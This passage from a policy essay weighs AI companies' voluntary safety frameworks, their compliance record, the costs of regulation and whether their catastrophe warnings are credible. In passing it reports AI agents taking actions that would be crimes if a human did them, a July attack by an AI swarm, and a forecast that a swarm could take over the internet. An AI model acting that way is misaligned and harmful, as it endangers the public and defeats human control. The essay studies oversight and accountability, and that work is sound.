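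The companies were just as vague about safeguards. None specified, for example, that attempts to get around its model's refusals must succeed less than 1 percent of the time. No company scored above 50 percent for explaining why its safeguards would be enough once a model crossed a threshold, or for clearly committing to stop development if they weren't.

These scores have limits, because the researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard and aviation had decades to develop the practices they borrowed. Other evaluators disagree about the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

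The finding about risk tolerance holds despite all of this, because it depends only on whether a company has published an acceptable probability of catastrophe, not on fine judgements about scores. This is awkward for the Seoul commitments, because the companies promised to stop if severe risks rose above a set level, but none of the 12 had stated that level in terms of risk.

The White House Accord addresses a different weakness, companies' risk governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Of the accord's six signatories, only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 25 percent on governance. If the other four set up internal teams and board committees and appoint outside auditors, that will be a large improvement. But without a stated risk tolerance, an auditor can confirm that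 a company's controls operate as designed and still have no basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is too high.

### The record of compliance

The fullest study of whether companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

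A low score in such a study can mean that a company broke its promise or only that it didn't disclose what it had done. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the low scores on securing model weights, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But the public can't distinguish a company that keeps its defences secret from one that has none, which is a weakness of the pledge itself. Stolen weights would let an attacker run a model without any of its developer's safeguards, so the pledge to protect them is among the commitments most relevant to catastrophic risk.

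The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a framework by February 2025. Wildeford, who was at the Paris summit that month, took the rush of new frameworks as a sign that the industry was serious. Twelve companies eventually published one. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not, among them France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed.

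Publishing a framework that promises to stop at a capability threshold does little to constrain a company if it can remove the threshold after crossing it, as xAI did. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Since they had appeared only in a draft, xAI could say that it had broken no threshold in force. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results.

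Changes like this happen outside safety policy too. In 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, citing competition and world politics. Wildeford concedes that the reversal might have been justified, since flexibility is one advantage of voluntary commitments. But for a catastrophic risk, companies will probably face the most pressure to be flexible when the commitment matters most, because a model powerful enough to cross a threshold is also likely to be valuable.

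#### Anthropic's research threshold

In its securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates AI research, which made it a test case for what happens after such a declaration. The threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic relied mainly on expectation.

Anthropic deserves some credit for this. It could have waited for proof from its current models, and the declaration invited scrutiny shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where misleading statements carry legal penalties. Those penalties give a company a much stronger incentive to be frank than it has in a voluntary policy, so the episode is weak evidence that voluntary thresholds work without legal enforcement.

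The declaration triggered the logs, security research and outside reviews that the policy promises for such models, along with the conditional promises about competitors. It did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic postponed its next large training run later that month, but Amodei did not present the delay as something the threshold required.

Records and reviews are needed to tell whether stronger measures are necessary, but they are a mild response and fall short of the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

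### Too weak or too burdensome

Some critics say these duties are far too weak for the harms that the companies and governments themselves describe, while others say the duties burden a valuable industry on the basis of speculation.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups accepted that voluntary agreements had brought some transparency but asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. The signatories range from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, criticized the accord itself on similar grounds. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce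 the harm to Americans.

Wildeford uses a dam collapse to show why the size of the harm matters. In 1911 a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed and killed 78 people, and the state responded with its first law on dam safety. Waiting for an accident before passing a law is a much worse plan if the first serious accident could kill millions. Aviation also had decades to turn its voluntary standards into law, and AI may not have that long.

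The opposite criticism varies in strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was fairly friendly to the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This narrows the dispute, since it suggests that people who distrust regulation can still welcome internal controls and outside audits while opposing a government mandate for them.

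Mandatory rules have met more opposition. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. The draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation. The bill's sponsors answered part of the complaint by applying the duties only to companies that spend heavily on AI research, so that smaller firms could avoid what Congressman Jay Obernolte's office called "unnecessary federal red tape". Like California's revenue threshold, this also exempts small firms whose models may one day be dangerous.

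Wildeford, who favours stronger rules in the long run, uses the National Environmental Policy Act to show how a well-meant rule can fail. The Act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of large projects. The full studies sometimes take more than four or five years, and lawsuits extend the delay, so the Act has held up clean energy. Rules for AI could go wrong in the same way, particularly since regulators would have to write them before anyone understood the harms well.

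#### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on the cost of these duties, and much of it concerns other kinds of AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, or around 4 percent of the system's €170,000 value. That percentage can't simply be applied to more expensive models, because a model that costs a thousand times as much to build does not need a thousand times as many reports.

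The companies' own conduct is better evidence. Twelve of them wrote safety frameworks before any American law required one, and six have agreed to hire outside auditors though no law requires it. OpenAI wrote a single framework to satisfy both California and the European Union, which suggests that overlapping laws need not double the work. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company adopts a measure, its rivals have a harder time calling it impractical. By that reasoning, a company could already have scored 54 percent by copying its peers.

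If each of the accord's six signatories needed 100 additional staff for controls, audits and reports, at $500,000 a person, the total cost would be $300 million a year. Suppose the yearly risk that AI helps to kill a million people is 0.1 percent, with an expected harm of $10 billion. The duties would then justify their cost if they removed 3 percent of that risk. If the yearly risk is 0.01 percent, they would have to remove 30 percent of it, and it is much harder to believe that paperwork and internal checks would achieve that.

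The burden argument is therefore a weak objection to publishing a framework, reporting incidents and admitting auditors, unless one thinks the risk is very small or the duties nearly useless. It is a stronger objection to licensing. Under the MONITOR Act, the largest burden might be the months a useful model spends waiting for approval, which would depend on how many qualified evaluators the regulator can find. A two-week wait would do little damage, but one as long as an environmental review could be a greater burden than all the staff and reports together.

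Critics who want stronger duties are right that a $1 million fine is small beside a catastrophe, and that a pledge with no penalty is weaker still. But a larger fine for breaking a vague framework would mostly give lawyers more reason to keep it vague. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by having the government set the standards. Officials would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to tell whether a model exceeds it, which none of the 12 companies had done in numbers.

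## Whether warnings from AI companies are credible evidence

Officials who set such standards would depend heavily on what AI companies choose to show them. OpenAI supplied the records of the July incident, Anthropic ran its own weapons-planning trial, and METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. The companies that hold this evidence also sell AI products, lobby on AI regulation and want to sell shares to the public.

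In its share prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks had 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's when it went public, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Critics have read such warnings as a bid for favourable rules, as advertising, and as proof that the people giving them don't act on their beliefs.

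### How far a warning should move a listener

Testimony is good evidence when the speaker would be unlikely to give it if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders see a 10 percent chance that a company's unreleased model has a dangerous ability. The company knows whether it does, and it issues a warning. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the danger is real is now

0.1 × d ÷ (0.1 × d + 0.9 × f)

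where d is the chance that the company would warn if the danger were real, and f is the chance that it would warn if there were none.

| What the company expects from warning | d | f | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large gain | 90 percent | 80 percent | 11 percent |
| A small gain | 90 percent | 30 percent | 25 percent |
| Neither gain nor loss | 90 percent | 5 percent | 67 percent |
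| A loss | 30 percent | 1 percent | 77 percent |

If an AI company profits from exaggerating a danger, its warning can be nearly worthless as evidence. That is a reason to ignore the warning and look for other evidence, but not to conclude that the danger is less likely than it seemed before the company spoke.

A company that expects to lose by warning will often keep quiet even when it sees danger, so its silence is weak evidence of safety. With the figures in the last row, silence lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10 to about 7 percent.

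Motives also affect some parts of a warning more than others. Amodei's September essay described the July attack, forecast what a stronger swarm could do, and asked for rules. Outside investigators had already examined the attack, and anyone can test the reasoning behind the forecast. A commercial interest could distort the request for rules the most.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. California had passed SB 53, with Anthropic's support, weeks earlier.

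Companies do sometimes capture their regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance carrier. An AI regulator with the power to license models could protect established companies in the same way. SB 53 gives officials no such power, so any advantage to established companies under that law would have to come from the cost of compliance. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $500 million.

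Open-source developers make a version of the charge that doesn't depend on money. Once they publish a model's weights, they can't recall the model or see what people do with it. If a rule requires developers to be able to shut their models down, a company that keeps its weights private can comply with modest engineering work, but an open developer may be unable to comply. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away.

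Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rebutted the accusation, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The text of SB 53 is a better defence than any of these statements, because its revenue threshold spares nearly all the start-ups that Sacks said he was worried about from the law's full duties.

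The exemption doesn't help a challenger just above the line or a large open-source developer. It is also missing from what Anthropic has asked for since. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, whatever the developer's revenue. A start-up that can afford that much computing can probably afford the tests. But if the tests take two months, an established company can keep selling its older models, while the start-up may have nothing else to sell.

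Another reply is that AI companies have opposed strict rules. California's SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53, and nearly all of the American technology industry opposed it, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. OpenAI opposed it too, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. If talk of catastrophe were a plot to get burdensome regulation, the industry should have welcomed the bill. But the opposition doesn't rule out a subtler plan, because a company that wanted to shape the rules would support mild ones and resist strict ones, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

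Karpf argues more narrowly that Amodei's proposals would all help Anthropic because they require rivals to adopt practices it already has, and this accusation is harder to answer. It fairly describes the testing and auditing rules, but is less fair to the June proposal as a whole, which would let the government block any model with unacceptable risks, including Anthropic's. A company that expects to pass a test will favour it whether it cares about safety or market share, so its support isn't evidence of either motive.

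By September 2026, Sacks had left his job as AI czar and was helping to lead the president's council of science advisers. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks dared the companies to slow down and told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would displace product liability. Suspicion is reasonable when competitors ask for permission to coordinate, but consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI and others over an alleged slowdown agreement within the week, so the legal risk was not a pretext. Product liability also works badly for harms larger than a company's assets.

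People who want strong regulation also worry about regulatory capture. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of capture therefore has little to do with the size of the danger. It is a reason to keep companies from drafting the rules, and people who think AI could kill millions have more reason than anyone to insist on that.

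### Danger as advertising

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies with enormous valuations have to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction. Serazio jokes that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies this argument to investors, who hear that the work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented funding.

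The timing has fed this suspicion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026, and three days later published a case for keeping open the option to pause AI. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's July commercial about asking "hard questions" implied AI could kill everyone. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts commercial ambition first, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

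Anthropic answers that it has called for regulation for several years, as its spokesperson told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Amodei signed the extinction statement more than three years before the prospectus, so the company didn't invent the danger for its share offering. The timing doesn't show that the warnings were ever bad for business, though, because AI companies were also raising money from private investors in 2023.

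The prospectus is a better test, because a company should emphasise the risk of extinction there if such warnings help sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found instead that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible. Serazio's own study of more than 70 AI commercials found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that advertisers mostly sell AI as useful and that the July commercial was unusual.

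The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little about whether its warnings are credible. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, because investors who were warned of a risk have a weaker claim that they were misled. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

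A company might claim that its next model will be astonishingly capable in order to promote it, but promotion is a poor explanation for OpenAI's account of the July attack. In that account, the company admitted that its staff had missed signs of trouble weeks earlier, and California and a non-profit then sued. Damaging admissions like that deserve more weight than essays about the future or Anthropic's six-week training delay, after which its shares rose.

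### The charge of inconsistency

Yoshua Bengio believes the warnings but objects to what the companies do about them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter published in October, he asked researchers who put safety first to quit. He wrote that the chief executives have often spoken about the risk but are not acting like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He rejects the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that it must build it before its rivals.

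A developer caught in a collective action problem can fear AI and still build it. This weakens the sceptical argument that people who really expected a catastrophe would stop. Many employees seem to see their own position this way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. But someone who stayed only for the salary could give the same explanation, so a person's decision to stay is weak evidence of what they believe.

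For years, Bengio played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. If that is common among people who build AI, their estimates of the danger may be too low. A company might exaggerate the danger for financial gain while its staff ignore it out of pride in their work, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

The sharpest inconsistency is between Anthropic's warnings and its prospectus. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the business plan that Anthropic presented to investors in October centres on achieving it, and the company said it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Both statements could be sincere if Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to everyone. But after telling investors this, Anthropic can't credibly promise to hold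 back alone, which strengthens the case for a binding rule without giving a reason to doubt the danger.

### Speakers with less to gain

If the companies' motives make their warnings less credible, it makes sense to look for witnesses without a product to sell. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human committed them, and that the companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He does not profit from frontier models, but he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, and the October letter is also a recruitment appeal. Public alarm probably helps LawZero raise money, though this is a much weaker conflict of interest than a share offering.

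Other warnings come from people who gave up jobs at AI companies. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accused both companies of "playing with our lives". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

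Resignations are good evidence of sincerity, and they make it hard to dismiss every warning as company marketing. They are weaker evidence of how large the risk is. If 1 percent of a company's 5,000 employees think a disaster is likely, 50 people could resign and give honest public warnings while their 4,950 colleagues disagree and publish nothing. Former employees also usually can't reveal the confidential evidence that might persuade an outsider.

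### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe do damage even if they are sincere, because they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, including military systems that already kill. *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible disaster is very large.

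The complaint is partly a claim about psychology, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The main groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

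The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

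One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third study, with 4,800 people, ratings were 0.11 points higher. The reported P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop as large as 0.42 points is unlikely in that sample.

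This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But people could rate themselves very worried about everything at once, whereas a legislature has limited hearing days and a foundation has a fixed budget, so time or money spent on one problem is unavailable for another. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how institutions divide either. They also tested a single set of headlines once, while the public has now read such stories for years.

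Researchers could test whether the warnings distract institutions from bias and surveillance by counting committee hearings, bills and grants on those issues before and after the surge of warnings in 2023. They could then compare the changes with those in countries or states where the warnings got less attention. SB 53's focus on catastrophe is consistent with such distraction, but it doesn't show that California would otherwise have passed a law on bias.

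Warnings about extinction may not be effective in a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a company that wanted to frighten voters into supporting regulation would have more success talking about unemployment than about extinction.

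### Access in place of trust

Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies could see the evidence for themselves instead of guessing at a company's motives, but this works only if they are independent. Karpf asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

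Staff also move in the other direction, as Benton did. A former insider knows where to look for problems, but may find it awkward to criticise friends. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf about little else, has also questioned METR's independence.

When a company redacts the evidence behind the evaluator METR's conclusions, the public has to trust METR instead of the company. That is an improvement, since METR has no models to sell, but the public still can't check the conclusions. A second evaluator could read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the missing parts support them. Evaluators could also decide what to withhold, leaving the company only a right to appeal, and a levy on all developers could pay the evaluators' salaries so that no single company could withdraw their funding.

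Evaluators could also make forecasts easier to check by choosing tests in advance. Amodei estimated that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a deadline that falls between March and September 2027. Without a test, people could still disagree afterward about whether a swarm "could" have done it. If evaluators chose one now, such as taking control of a large, well-defended simulated network and keeping it for a week, the result would count for or against the forecast regardless of why Amodei made it.

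The United States already has a public evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that some companies submit voluntarily. Those companies can therefore choose what the agency sees. The agency does not need to attract investors, but it answers to a president who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. Its officials may feel pressure to reassure the public, just as a safety non-profit may be inclined towards alarm.

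Opposite biases can be useful if both evaluators have full access. In the example of the unreleased model, suppose an evaluator would report a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. One such report raises the probability of danger from 10 to 25 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 50 percent. The second report would add much less if the evaluators shared funders, friends and assumptions.
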